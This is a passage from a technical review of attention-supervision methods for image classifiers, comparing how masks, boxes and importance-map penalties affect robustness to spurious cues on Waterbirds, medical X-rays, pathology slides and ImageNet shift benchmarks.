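Exact masks are expensive to draw on photographs, so Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested bounding boxes. Their preferred loss, the Energy loss, rewards the model for placing a large share of its importance inside the box. If $M$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A^+$ is the positive part of the importance map, that share is

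$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}A^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A^+_{ij}}$$

and training adds $-E$ to the loss, with a weight. Suppose the box contains a bird and some water. A model that puts all its importance on the bird gets a perfect score of 1. An $L_1$ loss, which compares the map with the box pixel by pixel, would still penalize that model for ignoring the water inside the box.

In their test on Waterbirds-100, Rao and colleagues used boxes on a random 1% of the training images. They trained B-cos networks, whose importance maps follow directly from the network's own computation, on two tasks. The first was the usual task of classifying the bird. The second was classifying the background as land or water, with a loss that rewarded importance outside the box. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs.

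| Training | Bird task, worst group | Bird task, overall | Background task, worst group | Background task, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| $L_1$ loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |

A gain of 12.7 points in worst-group accuracy is large for so few boxes, but the resulting 56.1% is not much better than guessing on a two-class task. The gains on the background task make it less likely that the loss helps simply by favouring objects in the middle of the picture. A general benefit of the penalty is harder to rule out, because Rao and colleagues did not report a control with boxes assigned to the wrong images.

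Rao and colleagues tested how few boxes are needed and how coarse they can be on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects with no planted cue. Boxes on 25 images, 1% of the training set, raised the share of importance inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Making the boxes up to 50% larger had almost no effect on models trained with the Energy loss but clearly worsened those trained with the $L_1$ loss.

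These VOC results concern plausibility, or where the importance falls. They don't show that 25 coarse boxes would make a model more accurate under distribution shift. On VOC, models that concentrated more on the objects usually classified somewhat less well, though a few improved by up to 1.4 points. Rao and colleagues attribute the usual decline to the similarity of the training and test images. If bicycles usually appear with riders in both, a model that ignores the riders loses useful information.

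### Penalizing gradients around each image

To catch cues that RRR misses because the gradient is flat at the training images, Ghitu and colleagues penalize the largest gradient they can find in the neighbourhood of each image:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

The mask $m$ is 1 on irrelevant pixels, so both the change $\xi$ and the penalty apply only there. The function $\tanh(10x_2)$ is flat at $x_2=\pm1$. The penalty detects the dependence on $x_2$ if $\epsilon$ is at least 1, because the neighbourhood then includes the steep part around zero.

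Finding the true maximum is intractable for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations: taking the worst of several random changes, searching for a bad change by following gradients, and computing an upper limit with interval bounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Decoy DERM consists of small skin images with planted decoys, and the plant photographs are the ones Heo and colleagues used.

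| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| RRR | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Neighbourhood, random changes | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Neighbourhood, gradient search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Neighbourhood, interval bounds | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

All the penalties beat ordinary training, and interval bounds did best on three of the four datasets. The ranking is less certain on the real photographs, where the standard deviation across runs was 21 points for RRR on the plant images and 9 points for interval bounds on ISIC.

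On ISIC, RRR raised worst-group accuracy but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. According to Ghitu and colleagues, RRR had made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch. The interval-bound version raised both figures, bringing the average to 85.4%. On Salient ImageNet, the gradient-search version made the model depend more on the object while keeping accuracy at 99.1%, the same as ordinary training, whereas RRR lowered it to 95.5%. Masks can therefore be used without the loss of accuracy that often comes with RRR.

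Ghitu and colleagues also removed masks from part of the Decoy MNIST training set. RRR's worst-group accuracy fell quickly as masks became scarcer, while the interval-bound version kept its accuracy until no masks were left. The number of annotations needed therefore depends heavily on the loss function.

### Gains without a misleading cue

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that most earlier methods train a model to avoid the wrong features without guiding it to the right ones. They also argue that the classification and attention losses can pull the weights in opposite directions, so their method alternates between the two. One step trains the whole network on the labels. The other blanks out everything except the relevant region, passes this masked image through the convolutional layers, and trains an extra layer so that the features of the full image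 resemble those of the masked one.

Tao and Shokri's most realistic test uses two bird species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which look almost identical except for beak size. The maps highlight the beak, so they are closer to a person's idea of what matters than an outline of the whole bird would be. Tao and Shokri planted a red square in the images of one species and a green square in those of the other, then tested on clean photographs. They did the same with drawings of foxes and cats and with drawings of triangles pointing up or down, planting a square on one side of the picture or the other. The table also includes their results for networks that never saw a planted square. All figures are percent accuracy on clean images.

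| Training images | Planted squares | Labels only | Gradient penalty (RRR) | Tao and Shokri's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 birds | No | 68.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| 60 birds | Yes | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | No | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | Yes | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| 100 triangles | No | 68.7 | 64.3 | 87.4 |
| 100 triangles | Yes | 60.6 | 57.5 | 78.4 |

The new method came first every time, but mostly not because it protected against the cue. The squares did no measurable harm to the bird classifiers, so the 18-point advantage there must come from something else. On the triangles, the new method lost 9 points to the squares and labels-only training lost 8. The new method lost noticeably less only on the foxes and cats, 18 points against 24. Here the maps seem to help models learn from very few images, which fits the theoretical result that a good constraint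 reduces the number of labels a model needs.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, examine more fully what happens without a planted cue. They add $\beta-\alpha$ to the classification loss, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the average Grad-CAM importance inside and outside a segmentation mask. They trained six kinds of network on images of breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers, and tested them on held-out images from the same collections, so there was no distribution shift.

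The loss changed the maps much more than it changed accuracy. For a vision transformer on the pet photographs, the overlap between map and mask rose from 7.9% to 79.9%. The maps also became somewhat more faithful, in that deleting the most important pixels reduced the model's confidence faster. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. The gains were as large as 12 points for two networks on the ultrasound scans and less than 1 point in several other cases. For the transformer on pets, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. In four video game tasks, agents trained with the loss scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

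Hundal and colleagues then replaced the masks with rough maps derived from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Transformers trained this way on the pet photographs had an overlap with the animals of 3.2%, compared with 80.2% for those trained on masks, but their accuracy was similar, at 85.9% and 85.5% respectively. Across all 18 combinations, neither kind of map had a consistent advantage in accuracy. At least on data like the training set, much greater overlap with the object does not necessarily make a model more accurate.

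### When the cue is part of the object

All the planted cues so far occupied their own region of the image. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) compared Decoy MNIST with ColoredMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour during training and the colours are reversed at test time. RRR reached 99.0% accuracy on Decoy MNIST but 0.1% on ColoredMNIST, where ordinary training also reached 0.1%. The two-feature model predicts this failure when the cue lies inside the permitted region, as a digit's colour does.

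Yang and colleagues did better with maps that a vision-language model drew automatically from the prompt "digit". Their network reached 64.9% on ColoredMNIST and 96.2% on Decoy MNIST. For ColoredMNIST, they reduced each map to a thin band along the digit's outline and trained the network on the maps alone for 11 epochs before adding the labels. Perhaps this worked because the network had to learn features that respond to edges before it could associate colours with labels. More detailed maps can therefore help against some cues inside the object, but only if someone knows that shape matters. The Decoy MNIST maps also relied on knowing the cue, since the prompts listed "corner patch" as background.

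### Using the masks to change the images

The most direct alternative to supervising a model's attention with a mask is to use the mask to delete the background. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, trained networks to recognize 200 bird species in ordinary photographs and tested them on the same species with Waterbirds backgrounds. A segmentation network supplied the masks. Blanking the background raised accuracy on the new backgrounds from 76.2% to 87.0% for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and from 68.4% to 88.8% for a vision transformer (ViT-B). It also slightly raised accuracy on the original backgrounds.

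These gains depend on masking the test images as well. In a separate experiment, Aniraj and colleagues trained only the final classification layer and tested the models on both masked and unmasked images. Training on masked images improved accuracy on the new backgrounds by 14.1 points for the convolutional network and 10.3 for the transformer when the test images were masked, but by only 1.3 and 5.5 points when they were not.

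Where the masking took place in the network also mattered. When Aniraj and colleagues removed the background positions from the network's last feature maps instead of masking the image, the convolutional network reached only 78.4% and the transformer 74.8%. Information from the background has probably spread to the bird's positions by that stage. This is a concern for attention supervision because Grad-CAM losses usually act on those late layers, so a map could lie entirely on the bird while the features at those positions still contain information about the background.

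Swapping backgrounds during training requires no masks at test time. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, annotators mark which cells of a coarse grid contain the bird in only 287 Waterbirds images. A small network learns from these marks to find the bird in the rest of the training set, another network fills in the hole left by removing it, and the classifier trains on birds pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Even when every training bird appeared on its usual type of background, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.4% to 92.2%. Filling the hole with the image's average colour instead lowered accuracy by only a few points. An older method that generates new images from exact outlines of every training bird reached 79.1%.

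These numbers can be compared with those from deep feature reweighting, a method that uses group labels, which record the background as well as the bird. It retrains only the last layer of a network, on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% for this method on the standard version of Waterbirds.

| Method | What people supply | Mismatched birds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, with the method |
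|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy loss | Boxes on 1% of images | None | 43.4% | 56.1% |
| Background swapping | Coarse masks on 287 images | None | 33.4% | 92.2% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Group labels | 5% | 73.2% | 92.9% |

Swapping seems to help much more than attention supervision when there are few annotations, and it comes close to the method with group labels. Without any mismatched birds to learn from, deep feature reweighting reached only 15.1% in the background-swapping experiments. The comparison between the first two rows is not fair, though, because the networks differ and 287 masks is several times as many annotations as 1% of the images. Swapping also uses its annotations to produce masks for the whole training set, whereas the Energy loss acted only on images with boxes. An attention loss could use those automatic masks too, which might narrow the gap. Dembinsky and colleagues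 made a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of method the same masks. Changing the images still worked better, but by a much smaller margin.

### Why not just remove the cue?

Tao and Shokri themselves object that if the misleading cue is known, removing it and training on clean data would be simpler and more effective than training a model to ignore it. This objection applies fully to the original Decoy MNIST experiment, where the mask marks only the grey square, so anyone with the mask could paint over the square.

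Tao and Shokri reply that people can mark what is relevant without knowing what might mislead the model. Someone who draws a box around a bird, or highlights its beak, doesn't need to think about water, and the same map also excludes any other cue outside the marked region. Marking the bird is much easier than listing every mistake a model could make. The boxes in the Waterbirds experiments fit this description, but the Decoy MNIST masks do not.

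The reply is a good reason to collect the maps, but it doesn't settle how to use them. A map of the relevant region also lets researchers blank out or replace the rest of the image without knowing the cue, and on Waterbirds that has worked better than a penalty. The case for a penalty therefore depends on changing the images having some disadvantage. Ross and colleagues point out that annotations may be imprecise, and that deleting a region removes it for good, whereas a penalty only discourages the model from using it.

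*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* gives some support for this worry. Masks that included too much background did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply when the masks missed parts of the bird. It is unclear whether attention supervision is more robust to that kind of error, because Rao and colleagues tested boxes larger than the object but none smaller.

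## Medical experiments with expert-drawn masks

Medicine is a natural place to try attention supervision because radiologists already outline lesions, and because medical images contain traces of the hospital that produced them, such as visible equipment or the effects of scanner settings, which a network can learn instead of the disease. Training the network to focus on the lesion might prevent it from relying on these traces. But scanner settings also affect how the lesion looks, and a doctor may need to see more than the lesion to diagnose the disease.

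### GradMask

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, adapted the idea behind RRR to diagnoses with two classes. If $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ are the network's scores for diseased and healthy, and $m$ is 1 outside the lesion and 0 inside it, their method adds this penalty to the classification loss:

$$\lambda\,\Big\|\,m\odot\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\Big\|_2$$

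A pixel that raises both scores equally adds nothing to GradMask's penalty, because it doesn't affect the diagnosis. RRR instead penalizes the gradient of the summed log probabilities. With two classes, this equals the gradient of $\hat y_1-\hat y_0$ multiplied by $1-2p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of disease. RRR's penalty therefore shrinks toward zero on images where $p$ is near 0.5, while GradMask's does not.

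Simpson and colleagues trained each network on only 64 or 128 scans and measured the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance). Over 20 runs, GradMask raised the average AUC from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans and from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreas scans, but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. These changes are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. The test scans also came from the same collections as the training scans, although GradMask was motivated mainly by hospital-specific artefacts.

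### Five treatments of the same network

Several of the same researchers then ran a more demanding comparison in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019; revised for publication in 2021). They expected networks with good OOD accuracy to have importance maps centred on the right anatomy. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, in the ordinary way and with five methods that use a mask during training but not at test time.

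RRR and GradMask penalize input gradients outside the mask. The other three treatments use a second copy of each image, $\tilde x$, in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order. Shuffling destroys any shapes in the background but keeps its overall brightness. ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\|o(x)-o(\tilde x)\|_2$$

where $o$ gives the features near the end of the network. The penalty is small if the network computes nearly the same features with and without a meaningful background. Adversarial invariance has a similar aim, but it trains a second network to guess from the features whether the image was masked, and trains the classifier to defeat those guesses. The simplest treatment, masked training, shows the classifier only the shuffled copies and then tests it on normal images.

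### Crosses, hospitals and X-ray views

In the synthetic task, the network has to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, a small box sits in one bottom corner when there is one cross and in the other when there are two. The corners swap in the validation and test images. The ordinary network relied on the box and scored an AUC of 0. With masked training, ActDiff or adversarial invariance, the network learned to count the crosses, although the adversarial method was much harder to train. GradMask and RRR stopped the network from following the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance.

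The next task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the diseased patients came from PadChest, and in the test set 90% came from NIH. Both classes and both collections were the same size, so the source of an X-ray was a strong but misleading cue. Viviano and colleagues used a circular mask rather than an expert's outline. It excluded the edges of the picture because earlier work had found networks relying on the patient's shoulder.

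The pneumonia task did use boxes that experts drew around the regions that indicate the disease. The cue was the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the chest from front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the images with pneumonia were taken in one direction, and in the test set most were taken in the other. Viviano and colleagues also built versions of both X-ray tasks without the planted correlation.

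The table gives averages over ten runs. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the most important pixels, divided by the total area they cover together. Input gradients measure each pixel's importance.

| Training | Hospital cue: AUC | Hospital cue: overlap | View cue: AUC | View cue: overlap | No hospital cue: AUC | No view cue: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
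| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial invariance | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With the hospital cue, the best treatment recovered less than a third of the lost performance. The gains were larger with the view cue, where the ordinary network did far worse than chance. Without a planted correlation, only GradMask on the heart task beat ordinary training, by 0.01, and some treatments made performance much worse. Masked training reduced pneumonia detection to chance, perhaps because a network trained only on the inside of the boxes learns little about the rest of the chest.

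### Overlap and generalization came apart

On the crosses, runs with more overlap between importance map and mask also had higher AUC. On the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no such relation. GradMask had the highest overlap on the view task but performed at chance. ActDiff had the highest AUC on that task but less overlap than ordinary training. An importance map that misrepresents what the model relies on could explain this mismatch, but the overlap also fell, from 0.08 to 0.04, when the team measured importance by blanking out parts of the image and recording how the output changed.

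They suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not be confined to one part of the image. A mask can separate the box from the crosses because the box occupies its own corner, but a change of X-ray view alters the lungs, shoulders and torso together. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned inside the mask can respond to something similar outside it. This would explain why the background still had importance at test time in networks trained to ignore it.

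Viviano and colleagues tested only medical images, with small samples and strong distribution shifts, and none of their methods can remove a cue that lies inside the mask. They say other settings need testing before anyone concludes that the relation doesn't exist.

Some of the individual numbers are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers chose settings, including the penalty weight and when to stop training, using validation images in which the cue was already reversed. In a second test, reported in an appendix, they gave the validation images the same misleading cue as the training images and fixed every penalty weight at 1. The gains with the hospital cue remained, with AUCs of 0.64 for ordinary training, 0.74 for GradMask and 0.78 for masked training. The gains with the view cue mostly disappeared. ActDiff scored 0.33 against 0.37 for ordinary training, and no method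 reached chance. The second test is closer to the situation of a hospital that doesn't know how its images will differ from the training data.

It is also unclear whether the ActDiff penalty caused the large gain with the view cue. When Viviano and colleagues searched a wider range of weights, the best weight was about $10^{-12}$, with an AUC of 0.71. They suspect the penalty is powerful when masks are small. But at that weight it adds almost nothing to the loss, so some other part of the procedure may be responsible. If so, that could explain why the importance maps did not move towards the mask.

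The poor results for RRR are weak evidence against it for a similar reason. The search covered weights from 0.0001 to 10 and selected the minimum on both X-ray tasks with a planted cue, so the RRR networks were probably close to ordinary networks. With the hospital cue, however, they also had a lower learning rate.

### When the lesion is too small a target

Planted correlations make the shift unusually severe. In *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022) tested RRR and ActDiff on shifts they had not created by planting correlations. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They used 1,170 of 5,777 X-rays from the NIH hospital for training and validation, then tested on X-rays from two other hospitals and on X-rays of older patients from the NIH and one of those two hospitals. The experts' masks outlined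 the abnormality itself.

Lesion masks lowered the AUC on all four OOD sets. Parmar and colleagues then tried two kinds of wider mask, one that enlarged the lesion outline and one that covered the periphery of both lungs. They also repeated the experiment with a larger pool of 8,540 images for training and validation.

| Images for training and validation | Method | MIMIC-CXR (another hospital) | CheXpert (another hospital) | CheXpert, older patients | NIH, older patients |
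|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,170 | Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.807 | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| 1,170 | RRR, lesion masks | 0.766 | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| 1,170 | ActDiff, lesion masks | 0.687 | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.698 |
| 1,170 | ActDiff, enlarged lesion masks | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.686 | 0.711 |
| 1,170 | ActDiff, lung periphery masks | 0.776 | 0.802 | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| 8,540 | Ordinary | 0.783 | 0.825 | 0.732 | 0.761 |
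| 8,540 | RRR, lung periphery masks | 0.804 | 0.828 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| 8,540 | ActDiff, lung periphery masks | 0.812 | 0.826 | 0.742 | 0.784 |

The idea for the wider mask came from an expert's recorded gaze, which covered most of the lungs, not just the lesion. A radiologist confirmed that the lung periphery matters most for diagnosing pneumothorax. In this condition, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, so the signs tend to appear along the lung's edge. An outline of one pocket of air leaves out the rest of that edge, including the normal parts that someone reading the image could compare it with.

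Choosing the right region seems to matter more than choosing a bigger one. With ActDiff and the smaller training set, enlarging the lesion outlines raised the average OOD AUC by about 0.02, while the lung periphery masks raised it by 0.06, which only brought ActDiff roughly level with ordinary training. With both the lung periphery masks and the larger training set, ActDiff and RRR beat ordinary training by 0.0135 on average. The advantage was fairly clear for ActDiff on the MIMIC-CXR images and on the older NIH patients, but most of the other differences are within the uncertainty of three runs. Ordinary training remained best on new images from the original source, with an AUC of 0.906 against 0.896 for RRR and 0.883 for ActDiff.

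Lost context may be only part of the explanation. The gains that Parmar and colleagues report imply that, with the larger training set, lesion masks gave an average OOD AUC of about 0.775, nearly the same as ordinary training. If the masks had only removed necessary evidence, more data should not have closed the gap. With the smaller set, the networks may also have had too few images to learn the diagnosis and satisfy the mask penalty at the same time.

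Deleting the background can also reduce accuracy when the mask is tight. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation program to remove everything outside the lungs, with either a narrow or a wide margin, and trained networks to recognize five abnormalities. The narrow margin consistently reduced the networks' accuracy at this task. The wide margin, which kept more of the area around the heart and the edges of the lungs, reduced it less and made the networks better at recognizing normal X-rays. All the images came from the NIH collection, so the loss did not depend on a shift between hospitals.

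### Masks of the whole lungs

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, obtained much larger gains with masks of the whole lungs. They chose tasks for which few X-ray collections contain both patients with the disease and people without it, so researchers commonly combine X-rays from different sources. In their tuberculosis training set, for example, every diseased patient came from one collection and every healthy person from another, which means a network can do very well by recognizing the collection.

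Their method, ISNet, penalizes importance assigned to pixels outside the lungs. It computes importance by layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the class score, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. The table gives AUC on X-rays from outside sources. GAIN, an earlier method, trains on Grad-CAM maps. The two-stage method uses one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them.

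| Training | COVID-19, pneumonia or normal | Tuberculosis or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| GAIN (Grad-CAM) | 0.724 | 0.676 |
| RRR (input gradients) | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| Two-stage, lungs cut out | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| ISNet (relevance propagation) | 0.952 | 0.809 |

On tuberculosis X-rays from the same sources as the training data, the ordinary network had an F1 score above 0.985, slightly better than ISNet's 0.974. On X-rays from other sources, its performance was close to chance, which suggests that it had mostly learned to recognize which collection an X-ray came from.

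These are probably the most favourable conditions for a mask, because the cue was extremely strong in training, much of it lay outside the lungs, and the lungs contain most of the evidence for these diseases. The masks outlined the lungs and were not expert outlines of the disease. A segmentation network produced them for the COVID-19 images, which makes the approach practical for large datasets.

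The type of importance map made a large difference. Bassi and colleagues added geometric shapes to the background of the COVID-19 X-rays, then paired the shapes with the wrong diseases at test time. ISNet's F1 score was 0.775 whether the shapes were helpful, absent or misleading. With misleading shapes, RRR scored 0.426 and ordinary training 0.195. ISNet's approach with a simpler map, the input gradient multiplied by the pixel values, scored only 0.417.

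They also tested a network trained on cut-out lungs on whole X-rays. Without the segmentation step, its F1 score on the outside COVID-19 images fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Viviano and colleagues had better results when they trained on masked images and tested on whole ones with the hospital cue. One reason may be that they shuffled the background instead of erasing it, so the test images differed less from the training images.

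### Cell nuclei as silhouettes

A mask of the right region doesn't remove a cue that affects the region itself, such as the colour of a tissue stain. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, avoided this problem in cancer detection by using a segmentation program to make masks that show cell nuclei as silhouettes, without colour or texture. Cancer changes the shape, size and arrangement of nuclei, and these features vary less between hospitals than staining does.

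For each tissue image $x$ and silhouette image $x'$, the network has to classify both correctly and produce similar features for them:

$$L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\|z-z'\|_2^2$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the features of the two images near the end of the network. For half the training examples, the method also blacks out everything in $x$ except the nuclei, which makes the features easier to match. The loss resembles ActDiff's, but ActDiff leaves the colour and texture inside the mask unchanged. At test time the network needs only the ordinary tissue image.

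For each hospital in the Camelyon17 collection, Tomar and colleagues trained ten networks on that hospital's images alone and tested them on the other four hospitals. They then tested these networks on breast tumours and on tumours from six other organs. The table gives average accuracy in percent. L2D, the strongest competing method, learns to generate varied versions of the training images.

| Training | Other hospitals | Breast tumours | Other organs |
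|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 56.3 | 54.5 |
| Nuclear masks | 89.2 | 72.3 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary, with random colour changes and blur | 85.5 | 71.7 | 65.6 |
| L2D, with random colour changes and blur | 89.1 | 75.1 | 69.1 |
| Nuclear masks, with random colour changes and blur | 91.8 | 78.8 | 70.6 |

Training with the masks scored nearly 27 points higher than ordinary training at other hospitals. But randomly changing colours and blurring the training images added 23 points without any masks, so the fairest estimate of the masks' contribution is the 6.3-point gain when both networks were trained with these image changes. That gain is still substantial and held up on two external datasets that Tomar and colleagues used only once, at the end of the project. The method did worse than L2D on kidney and endometrial tumours.

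Further tests suggest that the networks used the nuclei. Accuracy barely changed when Tomar and colleagues filled each nucleus with a uniform dark colour, but it fell to chance when they removed the nuclei and filled in the gaps. Removing the feature-matching term from the loss lowered accuracy at other hospitals from 91.8% to 87.8%. The evidence covers only one task, and nearly all of it comes from one type of network.

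### Recent evidence from new hospitals

Few studies train models on radiologists' markings and then test them on images from a new hospital. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 networks on chest X-rays from the Vietnamese VinDr-CXR collection, most of them with a loss that moved Grad-CAM maps towards radiologists' boxes. The maps matched the boxes better, but accuracy stayed about the same. Hossain (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, reports that anatomical guidance consistently improved classification on eight medical datasets, including skin images, X-rays and heart scans. Neither study establishes that the guidance helps on images from a new hospital.

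In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) did test networks at new hospitals, but they trained them without masks. They trained the networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. To see whether importance maps could reveal which diagnoses were wrong, they measured how strongly the map for each positive diagnosis was concentrated on the chest. Their convolutional network's maps were almost always concentrated there, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

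This measure separated correct positive diagnoses from false alarms with an AUC of 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better at all three, with 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding the map to a confidence-based detector never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. These results support the doubts of Viviano and colleagues about using importance maps to diagnose poor generalization, though a measure based on the whole chest can't show whether a network has found the right lesion.

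Some of the errors at the new hospitals had little to do with location within the image. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked X-rays fairly well by how likely they were to show fluid in the lungs, with an AUC of 0.83. But Chapagai and colleagues had set the cut-off for a positive diagnosis on NIH images, and it was far too high for Stanford's. The network detected 42.4% of these cases at the NIH and 0.8% at Stanford. They recommend resetting the cut-off using a sample of local images, which requires no masks.

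## Object recognition tests under natural distribution shift

Chest X-ray classifiers distinguish a few diseases in fairly standard images, whereas ImageNet classifiers must recognize a thousand kinds of object in varied settings. Several groups have applied attention supervision to ImageNet classifiers and tested them on benchmarks such as ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They planted no spurious cue in the images, and nobody designed these benchmarks to suit attention supervision, so a gain here is more persuasive than one on Waterbirds. It is also harder to explain, because the test photographs differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once.

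### Fine-tuning on object masks

In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) set out to correct two faults in the importance maps of vision transformers. The maps often assigned much of the importance to the background, and they sometimes highlighted only a few scattered spots within the object. One model classified a lemon as a golf ball, apparently because of the grass behind it, and another classified a tank as a tram because of the cables overhead.

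Their importance map resembles attention rollout, but it depends on the class. At each layer, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight and average the positive products. They then combine the layers by matrix multiplication. Let $R$ be the resulting map, with 1 as its highest possible value, $S$ the object mask (1 on the object, 0 elsewhere) and $\hat y$ the class that the model currently predicts. Fine-tuning minimizes

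$$L=0.8\big[\,2\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(R\odot(1-S),\,0\big)+0.3\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(R\odot S,\,1\big)\big]+0.2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat y\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and CE is cross-entropy. The background term pushes importance outside the object towards zero. The foreground term raises importance over the whole object, but it has a small weight, because the model should still be able to concentrate on distinctive parts. The confidence term makes the model surer of whatever it already predicts, which helps to stop the other two terms from ruining the classifier.

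Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained transformers on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. They used the same loss weights for every model and usually chose the highest learning rate that lowered accuracy on ordinary validation images by no more than 2–3%. The learning rate was therefore not tuned to the shifted data, unlike the settings in several of the medical and planted-cue experiments.

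The table gives percent accuracy for ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, and the average change in points across all seven models.

| Test images | ViT-B, original | ViT-B, GradMask | ViT-B, RRR | ViT-B, new method | Seven models, human masks | Seven models, automatic masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 80.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 (a new test set like the original) | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
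| ImageNet-A | 16.0 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 24.1 | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 | 36.7 | 38.1 | 42.2 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 36.3 | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 36.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

All seven models became more accurate on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Their standard accuracy fell slightly on average, so these gains count under both definitions of effective robustness. The models were still far from robust after fine-tuning. ViT-B, for example, misclassified three quarters of ImageNet-A.

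The gains were much smaller on art and sketches. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the plain or missing backgrounds in those images, which leave a model little to gain from ignoring the background.

GradMask and RRR also improved ViT-B on every shifted benchmark without reducing its standard accuracy, but by less than the new method. The difference is partly due to the importance map, because both methods penalize input gradients, which are less stable in transformers. Chefer and colleagues had to tune the two methods separately for each model and could not run them successfully on the largest ones. On one of the smaller transformers, GradMask scored 37.6% on ObjectNet, compared with 38.7% for the new method.

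### Where the gains came from

Automatic masks worked as well as human outlines or slightly better. They came from TokenCut, a program that locates the main object using a transformer trained without labels. The confidence term doesn't need the true label, so with automatic masks the procedure needs no human input beyond the labels that trained the original classifier. These results are good evidence that moving importance onto the object helps, but they give little reason to think that a person's judgement of what matters adds anything.

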